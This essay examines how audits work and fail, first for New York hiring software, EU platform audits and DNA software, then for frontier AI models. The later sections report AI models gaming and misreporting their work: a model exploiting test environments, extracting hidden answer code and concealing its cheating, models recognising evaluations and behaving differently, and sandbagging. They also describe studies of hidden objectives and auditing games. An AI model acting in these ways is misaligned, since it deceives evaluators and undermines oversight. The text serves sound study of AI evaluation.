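For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits after hundreds of hours of searching. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one.

Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, where nearly all of the ratios were above 0.8, because the earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. Some low ratios will occur by chance in small groups, and others may reflect real discrimination. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none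 from sex alone.

The more serious problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. For a group with a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants of unknown background, the selection rate could lie anywhere between

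s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower figure applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the software rejected them, and the upper figure applies if they all belonged to the group and it selected them. Suppose 80 of 200 women advance, half of the men do, and 50 applicants do not state their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.8, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.04 if the men's rate stays the same.

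On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to make many of the reassuring figures unreliable.

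Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores produce ratios near 1 for any large group, however the software treats real applicants, so that audit was a ritual that could not detect bias.

More than half of the audits (54%) also contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if every group is compared with the group with the highest rate. The auditors had interpreted even this simple comparison differently, so it is not surprising that they disagree about broader duties.

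### How the auditors saw it

The calculation is easy, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that getting the data was difficult. The law binds the employer, but the software vendor usually holds the records. Auditors had to negotiate with vendors who worried about trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access to data. Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible.

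When data on race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from applicants' names, although the rules forbid this. One client had no records of sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly half male. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that their own firm would not. Nobody tested the audits by planting errors or repeating the calculations, as the researchers in Gujarat did, so there is no way to tell how often this happened.

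The auditors also disagreed about what independence means. Some helped clients prepare for the audit or advised them on how to fix problems, and one said that working closely with a client improved the audit. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two of them refused to call themselves auditors. Another department of the employer conducted some of the early audits. For some audit firms, advice and other services of the kind that Sarbanes-Oxley restricts were more profitable than the audit.

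Not everything in the interviews supports the critics. One auditor said the audits had led clients to document their software in one place and to talk about its risks. Employees then felt entitled to a say in how the company used it. Clients who at first denied that their tools could be biased sometimes changed their minds after seeing the numbers. These reports come from people who sell audits, so they warrant some caution, but they describe the sort of improvement that Power's fourth premise leaves out.

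### The city's own checks

Enforcement in the first two years depended mostly on complaints. An applicant could complain only if she knew that software had assessed her and that the employer should have published an audit. Employers that ignored the law were the least likely to tell her. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city received two complaints in two years.

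In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". His staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% went to the wrong place.

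These figures help explain why so few employers published their audits. A year-long violation could cost $547,500 at the highest daily rate. If an employer had a 1-in-17 chance of being caught, its expected fine would be about $32,000, even if the city reviewed it every year. A single discrimination suit could cost far more, so an employer with a bad ratio had good reason not to publish.

The review was an audit of the city's own enforcement, and it worked because the state's auditors looked at the employers again instead of reading the city's files about them. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the recommendations. DCI sells audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect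 employees. Neither step sets a minimum ratio or requires anyone to repair a biased tool.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. Each must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them.

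Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act and any promises it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. Auditors must give reasonable assurance, as in an audit of company accounts. They rate compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to say what it will do, or to justify doing something else.

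A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This stops a platform from hiding one serious breach among dozens of trivial successes, but it also means that readers learn little from the overall opinion, because a platform that failed one duty gets the same opinion as one that failed thirty. To learn more, they have to read the separate conclusions in the report, which the platform must publish, with confidential parts removed, within three months of receiving it.

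The platform chooses its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. The Act tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor may not sell the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it, and may not charge a fee that depends on the result. It can keep the same client for up to ten consecutive years, which gives it time to learn how the platform works but also a financial reason to avoid losing the contract.

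Companies published the first reports in late 2024 and a second round a year later. In the first round, the accounting firm EY audited Google and Meta, the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors under New York's law, audited Wikipedia. Some of the reports contained negative conclusions, so paying for the audit did not guarantee a clean result. In this respect the European audits look better than the usual audits in Gujarat, but nobody knows how many breaches the auditors missed because there is no independent measurement.

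### Who decides what "timely" means

A platform must decide on reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". An auditor can check this only after someone has decided how fast "timely" is. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can comment on these benchmarks or reject them, but still starts from them.

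Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports and the auditor tolerates delay in up to 5% of them.

| Meaning of "timely" | Reports handled in time | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 60% | Negative |
| Within three days | 96% | Positive |
| Within a week | 100% | Positive |

The evidence is the same in every row. Even if an auditor counted all 10,000 reports correctly, the conclusion would still depend on a choice she made with the company paying her. A week might be reasonable for a complicated copyright dispute but far too long for a threat of violence.

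Systemic risk is even harder to audit, because the platform itself must first "diligently identify, analyse and assess" it. An auditor could confirm that the platform held workshops, consulted experts and wrote a long document, but never assess whether its recommendation software harms teenagers. Such an audit would be "control of control", a check on the platform's procedures rather than on the risk itself. However, the rules also allow auditors to test algorithms directly.

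Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, reviewed the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, along with audit firms' advertising and responses to public consultations. For about a decade, academics had been developing ways to test algorithms from outside. Writing before the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out, Terzis and colleagues feared that these methods would not survive "the standardising grip of traditional auditors", or would get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. Large accounting firms already have templates for testing controls, and would probably turn a new kind of investigation into a familiar one. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, had noted that KPMG and Deloitte were marketing audits of algorithms.

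The warning is plausible, and it closely resembles Power's account of how financial auditing spread. But in New York, without standardization, auditors used different definitions of a simple ratio, and Gerchick's team struggled to compare their reports. Some uniformity would be welcome, as long as it applies to how auditors report their findings and doesn't restrict how they look for problems.

The Act also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator ask a platform for internal data to study systemic risks, a safeguard that New York's law lacks. The platform neither chooses nor pays these researchers. They will study only the questions that interest them, but an auditor would find it hard to ignore a study that contradicted the audit.

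### The Commission's decision on X

In December 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, ruled for the first time that a platform had broken it. The Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. X sold blue check marks, which had once marked accounts it had verified, in a way that could deceive users. Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information and was hard to use. X also obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

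Decisions like this could eventually provide the missing detection rates for these audits. For each breach the Commission establishes, anyone can check what the auditor concluded about the same duty in the same period.

X is a poor first test of whether auditors can find breaches on their own, because the Commission announced its preliminary view of all three breaches in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. A negative conclusion would be weak evidence of that ability, since the auditor would already have known the Commission's view. A positive conclusion would be more revealing, because the auditor would have passed something the regulator had publicly called a violation. Even comparing audits with a long series of decisions would probably make auditors look better than they are, because the Commission tends to pursue breaches that are already conspicuous.

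The comparison also works better for some breaches than for others. If there is a disagreement about the advertising archive, someone else can search it and count the missing entries. But the auditor and the Commission might agree on every fact about the check marks and still disagree about whether the design is deceptive.

### DNA software that met the standard

American crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits the theory that the suspect contributed to the sample with how well it fits the theory that he did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

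Before using such software in real cases, a laboratory must test it on samples with known answers. One purpose is to find the software's limits, such as the largest number of contributors it can handle reliably. A technical standard, ASB 018, specifies what these tests should cover. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared the standard with five published test reports. They call the tests audits, though the laboratory doing the testing is less independent than most auditors because it also wants to use the software.

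All five reports could reasonably count as complying with the standard, but they fell short of its aims at every stage. The standard was meant to get laboratories to limit the software's use based on the failures they observed. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details outsiders would need to verify their claims, and mostly covered tests of the software by itself, although an analyst's choices can strongly affect the result.

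The standard's wording made this possible because it often requires a laboratory to "address" or "consider" something. Suppose the software wrongly implicates an innocent person in none of 40 tests on samples from two people, one of 40 on samples from three, and nine of 40 on samples from four. In a useful report, the laboratory would tell analysts not to use the software on samples from four people. But it could arguably also comply by printing the figures and stating that it had considered the number of people in a sample.

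Judges may rely on compliance when they decide whether a jury should see the evidence. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results. The study by Jin and colleagues shows that a judge learns less from a laboratory's compliance than she may think, though it doesn't show that the software gave wrong answers. They studied only five reports and judged them against goals they had partly inferred from the standard and its factsheet.

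### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make an inadequate system look sound. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, in which a company gets credit for helping the environment while doing little. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. Such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, so even an accurate one can be a poor guide to whether the company respects privacy.

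Another of its examples seems less convincing, because an audit that produces damning headlines hardly makes the company look sound, even if little changes afterwards. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit, and the final report in 2020 said that some of the company's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations but not all, and the audit's weakness was that nobody could make the company act.

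The New York audits include better examples of audits as rituals of verification. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently did not say how many people were in each group. Another report relied entirely on test data and marked every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

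A narrow audit becomes audit-washing when people claim that it shows more than it does. An employer that publishes an accurate impact ratio for one comparison at one stage of hiring misleads readers if it calls the result "bias-free", but not if it states those limits.

### What narrow audits bring into the open

Almost everything researchers know about the failings of New York's audits comes from reports the law forced employers to publish. Before 2023, an outsider could rarely learn which hiring software a company used, let alone how often it advanced Black and white applicants. Gerchick's team turned the reports into a public dataset, which other researchers can use to track a tool from year to year. Combining the reports also exposed oddities that no single report would reveal. For instance, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that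 seemed to include some of the same underlying results.

The law also changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. This helped applicants only if the people who made the decisions instead were fairer than the software, and no law requires an audit of their decisions.

The tests of DNA software provide the strongest case for a narrow audit. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories had established in their own tests. The tests only had to set a limit clearly enough for a judge to see that the prosecution had exceeded it, without settling whether the software was reliable in general.

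New York has no central collection of audits, which makes them hard to find, and some employers and auditors have erased earlier results by posting new reports at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place. They also want employers to keep old reports online and use a format that computers can read. These changes would not make the impact ratio a better measure of fair hiring, but they would cost little, and applicants would no longer need half an hour to find out whether a report exists.

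## Opacity: testing AI models that nobody can fully explain

A crime laboratory can test its DNA software on samples with known answers. Nobody can do this for everything people ask of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Copies of such a model may be drafting a tenancy agreement, repairing a hospital's database and talking to a lonely teenager at the same time. An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves in all of these settings can observe it only in her tests.

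### From tests to use

Knowing how a system works usually helps an auditor infer how it behaves in cases she hasn't examined. If hiring software contains a rule that rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience, an auditor who reads the rule knows how it will apply to future applicants. If the software is a neural network that learned from past hiring decisions, there is no such rule to read. She can test it on ten thousand invented applications, but how much she learns about its treatment of the next real one depends on how closely that application resembles those she tested.

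This gives Power's first premise a form that is specific to AI. An auditor can check how a model behaves in tests, but what matters is how it behaves in use. For most products, knowing how the mechanism works lets an auditor infer one from the other. Large neural networks are only partly understood, so a clean result rests mostly on a sample of behaviour. If this is right, the gap between what can be checked and what matters is wider for a chatbot than for a bakery, even when the auditor is honest, well paid and free to look wherever she likes.

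AI models that nobody can fully explain may still be auditable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates auditability from explainability. It says auditability depends on such things as documentation, access to logs and traceable data, which a company can provide even for a system that nobody can explain. For example, an auditor can confirm that the company released the same version it tested without knowing how that version works. But the paper also counts opacity among the main technical barriers to auditing AI. An auditor who can't understand the model may well spend her time on the paperwork instead. This is again the control of control, in which the auditor checks the company's own controls rather than the model.

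### Why nobody can read the model

A neural network is a long list of numbers called weights, and a frontier model has many billions of them. A language model turns text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual next words, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the program adjusts the weights to favour answers that people or other programs have rated highly.

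Engineers choose the data, the layers and the ratings, but nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The opacity therefore doesn't come from secrecy. Unlike the bakery's managers, who understand their ovens, a developer can print out every weight and still be unable to identify the ones that make the model refuse a dangerous request.

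The individual parts of a neural network rarely have only one job. A single unit might respond to legal citations, Korean text and soup recipes. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. Removing a part to see what stops working can therefore disturb several unrelated abilities at once.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. One of its tools is the probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the input is a question or a statement. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into thousands of "features", some of which people can recognise as a topic or a tone. By mid-2024 researchers could do this in models with billions of weights. They can also strengthen a feature and see whether the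 model's answers change, which is better evidence than a correlation that the model uses the feature. In some cases they have traced a series of steps, called a circuit, from the input to the answer.

An auditor would most like to confirm that something is absent from a model, such as anything that would lead it to deceive its users. No current method can do this for a frontier model. A probe can show that information is present in the network without showing that the model uses it. Two sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers can find different features in the same model. Barez and colleagues conclude that these methods are hard to scale to frontier models and that their benefit for safety is largely untested. They also list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of the research. For example, a diagram of an "honesty feature" could reassure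 a board of directors much more than it should.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Without a reliable view of the inside, the auditor has to count failures in tests. Suppose the model fails in a share p of uses. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

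If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
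| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Whether 30,000 is alarming depends on the kind of failure. A company would be pleased if its chatbot were rude only 30,000 times in 100 million conversations, but nobody would accept that many useful answers to people planning a poisoning. An auditor would need 30 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that there would be no more than ten failures in 100 million uses.

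People who want the model to fail make this worse, because they can keep trying. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, someone who automates 10,000 varied attempts has about a 95% chance of making the model fail at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write a hundred scenarios and produce a hundred variations of each by changing names and details. If the model treats all the variations of a scenario alike, 10,000 tests contain little more information than 100, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If the program that marks the answers catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

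The most important assumption is that the tests resemble use. A model might give dangerous medical advice in one of every 200 very long conversations and never in short ones. Suppose long conversations make up 1% of the auditor's 10,000 tests but 20% of real use. She would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures, in which case she would report a failure rate below 0.03%. But 100 million real conversations would include 100,000 failures, more than three times as many as her upper limit implies. More tests of the same kind would eventually expose the problem, but if she had known that length mattered, she could have found it much sooner by testing more long conversations. Knowing how the model works would be most useful here, because it could help her identify which differences between tests and use matter.

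Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. He also thought the findings could be very meaningful, and cited what he called fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal.

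### Models that recognise a test

A test can be recognisably different from real use. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy and complete, and a safety scenario may involve an invented company with an implausibly convenient set of unlocked files. If a model detects such signs and behaves differently, a clean result shows only how it behaves in tests.

Evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested built up in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) recounts several of the findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are lower limits, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning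 it.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a real need or tested the model. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and within each of the three closed model families the newest model did best.

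The study measured whether models can spot tests when asked, which is different from whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The models may also do better or worse on a company's real traffic than on the public conversations in the study. Every model judged conversations written by Claude to be less test-like than those written by other models, so a study that doesn't account for which model wrote its real conversations can rank the models in the wrong order.

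There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several teams that altered the internal activity linked to this recognition and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also warned that some models can tell tests from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the ability to recognise tests in 37 open models, so it isn't confined to the largest companies' products. The paper also argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

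A model can look more dangerous in a test than it is if it takes the scenario for a simulation and does something harmful because it infers that nobody will get hurt. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model that can recognise tests may leave an auditor with a much smaller useful sample. Suppose it recognises 90% of her 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, or up to 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. If it recognises all of them, she has learned nothing about its ordinary behaviour, however many she ran. She could check whether recognition changes its behaviour by disguising some tests as ordinary use and comparing the results, though next year's model may recognise a disguise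 that works on this year's.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what people intend. The model had said so often it might be in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Financial auditors can also decline to give an opinion, which an auditor who was only there to comfort people would not do.

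### When the test is wrong

A benchmark can also mislead when the model does nothing unusual. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time one of the most widely used measures of how well AI models write software. Each problem describes a real fault in a public program. The model has to repair the fault, and hidden software tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removing the bad ones.

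OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, audited the company's own benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions for not matching some unstated detail. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.

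That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, apparently close to that limit. But every frontier model that OpenAI checked must have seen some of the problems in training, because it could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The flawed tests lowered the models' scores and the leaked answers raised them, so adding or subtracting a few points could not correct the results.

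OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some of the broken problems had tests that were too lenient rather than too strict, so an incomplete repair could pass.

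Replacing a failed test with another that also fails is close to what Power's fifth premise predicts. Still, the company looked for the faults, published them and stopped relying on the score, and its examples are specific enough for other programmers to check. This was possible because programmers can usually tell whether a repair works. It would be much harder to show that a test of honesty had marked 16% of its cases wrongly.

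### Eleven hours or 270

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran into a different measurement problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured in human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

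METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. On one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
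|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done properly, but it may understate what the model could do, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though getting around the rules also takes some ability. Leaving the cheating attempts out avoids classifying them, but it removes data mostly from the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the range stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

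METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. An evaluator more interested in reassurance could have presented 11 hours, the figure from METR's standard method, as its single result and put the others in an appendix. METR did draw a more modest conclusion from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It did not believe that the model was far ahead of others or could fully automate AI research.

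METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, and OpenAI had told METR, so METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

This has the same weakness as Power's claim about decoupling and colonization, because both good and bad behaviour can count as grounds for concern. METR partly avoids it by naming what would distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to hide its bad behaviour. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual tests before release don't provide.

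### Medicines and finance directors

Medicine seems to show that people can establish that something is safe without understanding how it works. Bayer sold aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still debate how lithium stabilizes mood in people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve a medicine mainly because it worked in controlled trials, and they do not require an explanation of why it worked.

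This is a good objection to the idea that opacity alone makes testing worthless. But trials support conclusions about later patients for reasons that apply less well to AI. A drug's chemistry stays the same after the trial, while a developer may replace its model within months. Patients in trials are often younger and healthier than those who take the drug later, but their livers work in much the same way. A pill also can't detect that it is in a trial, while an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested.

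Medicine doesn't rely on trials alone either. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 cases among a million users. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm after approval, and sometimes a drug comes off the market. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, when a longer trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An AI developer could in principle watch for harm more closely than a drug company can, because the conversations pass through its own computers. It loses this advantage if it publishes its weights for others to run.

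Auditors have done useful work on human organizations, even though nobody can explain the inner workings of the people in them. The bakery's auditor can't read the finance director's mind, and the director behaves differently when the auditor is in the room. Recognizing a test is not new, since slightly fewer patients died in American hospitals during the week of an accreditation survey.

Financial auditors can draw on what they know about people in general, including what tempts them and what they fear. A large fraud usually needs several people to keep quiet, and tips expose far more frauds than auditors do. The missing money also has to go somewhere, and the bank will confirm how much is left. When a model gives a harmful answer, there may be no such trace outside the conversation and no colleague who knows about it. If one accountant in a thousand is dishonest, most clients are safe,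 but a fault in a model is present in every copy.

In other respects, a model is easier to audit than a company. Researchers can return a model to the same starting state, run the same test a thousand times with small variations, and observe which parts of the model respond. No auditor could test a finance director's response to a bribe this way. Researchers can also deliberately give a model a fault and check whether an auditor finds it, which is the most direct way to measure a detection rate.

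### Planting faults for auditors to find

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained the model to seek high scores from the programs that rate AI answers during training, by exploiting those programs' supposed biases, and not to admit this. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

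The fourth team had what testers call black-box access, meaning it could see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets testers examine or alter the network's internal activity. Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The three successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the result can't show which mattered more.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI systems play the auditor. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator found the same hidden aim in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended largely on tools for examining the network and searching its training data. Anthropic developed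 the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so the rate could be lower on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely disclosed the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

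| What the investigator could use | Share of runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment of the network meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

More access did not always help. The investigator relied too heavily on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. The adjustment for honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. The tool in the last row, which needs no access to the network's internals, beat every white-box tool in the study. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the investigators in AuditBench couldn't search the training data, and that search may have mattered most in the earlier ones. An evaluator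 negotiating for access might therefore do better to ask for training data than for weights.

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which group it resembles. Even with a 35.5% success rate and no false alarms, her clean report should raise a reader's confidence in the model from 90% to only about 93%, by the Bayesian calculation used for company accounts.

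She would probably raise some false alarms, but AuditBench can't show how many, because every model in it had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by Britain's AI Security Institute that included models with nothing to hide. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed abilities during tests, and another team had to identify which ones. The auditors classified only one model correctly. They wrongly accused all three that were hiding nothing and missed one of the two that were. When they were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly. The training brought out the hidden abilities of both models that had them, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it was better at removing concealment than at identifying it.

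The first team had set out to fool the second, so this experiment is closer to auditing a dishonest developer than an ordinary one. In all of these experiments, researchers planted the fault. A planted fault can be easier to find than one that arose by itself, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they mostly used one underlying model.

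The detection rates are low, but they have been measured. Nobody knows the equivalent rates for New York's hiring audits or for most audits of company accounts. A regulator could go further and slip a few doctored models in among the real ones it sends to an evaluator. This would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the regulator would already know the right answer because it planted the fault.

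## Independence and access: who audits frontier AI companies and on what terms

A regulator could include doctored models among those an evaluator tests only if it had some control over the evaluator's work. In late 2026, the AI company usually has most of that control. It decides which outsiders may test its models before release, how long they have, and often what they may publish, so readers of a report that found no problems need to know what terms the evaluators agreed to.

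### Four business days with Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models know about dangerous biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its public release. It reduced the scope of its tests and in the end got four days. NPR took these figures from a disclosure that SecureBio made under AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators state their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

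Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator turns down an offer of four days of access, it may get no access at all, and the company can ask a less demanding evaluator instead.

METR signed a non-disclosure agreement before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed both facts at the top of the report, and it still described the model's cheating and published three very different estimates. But readers can't tell whether an earlier draft contained more damaging findings.

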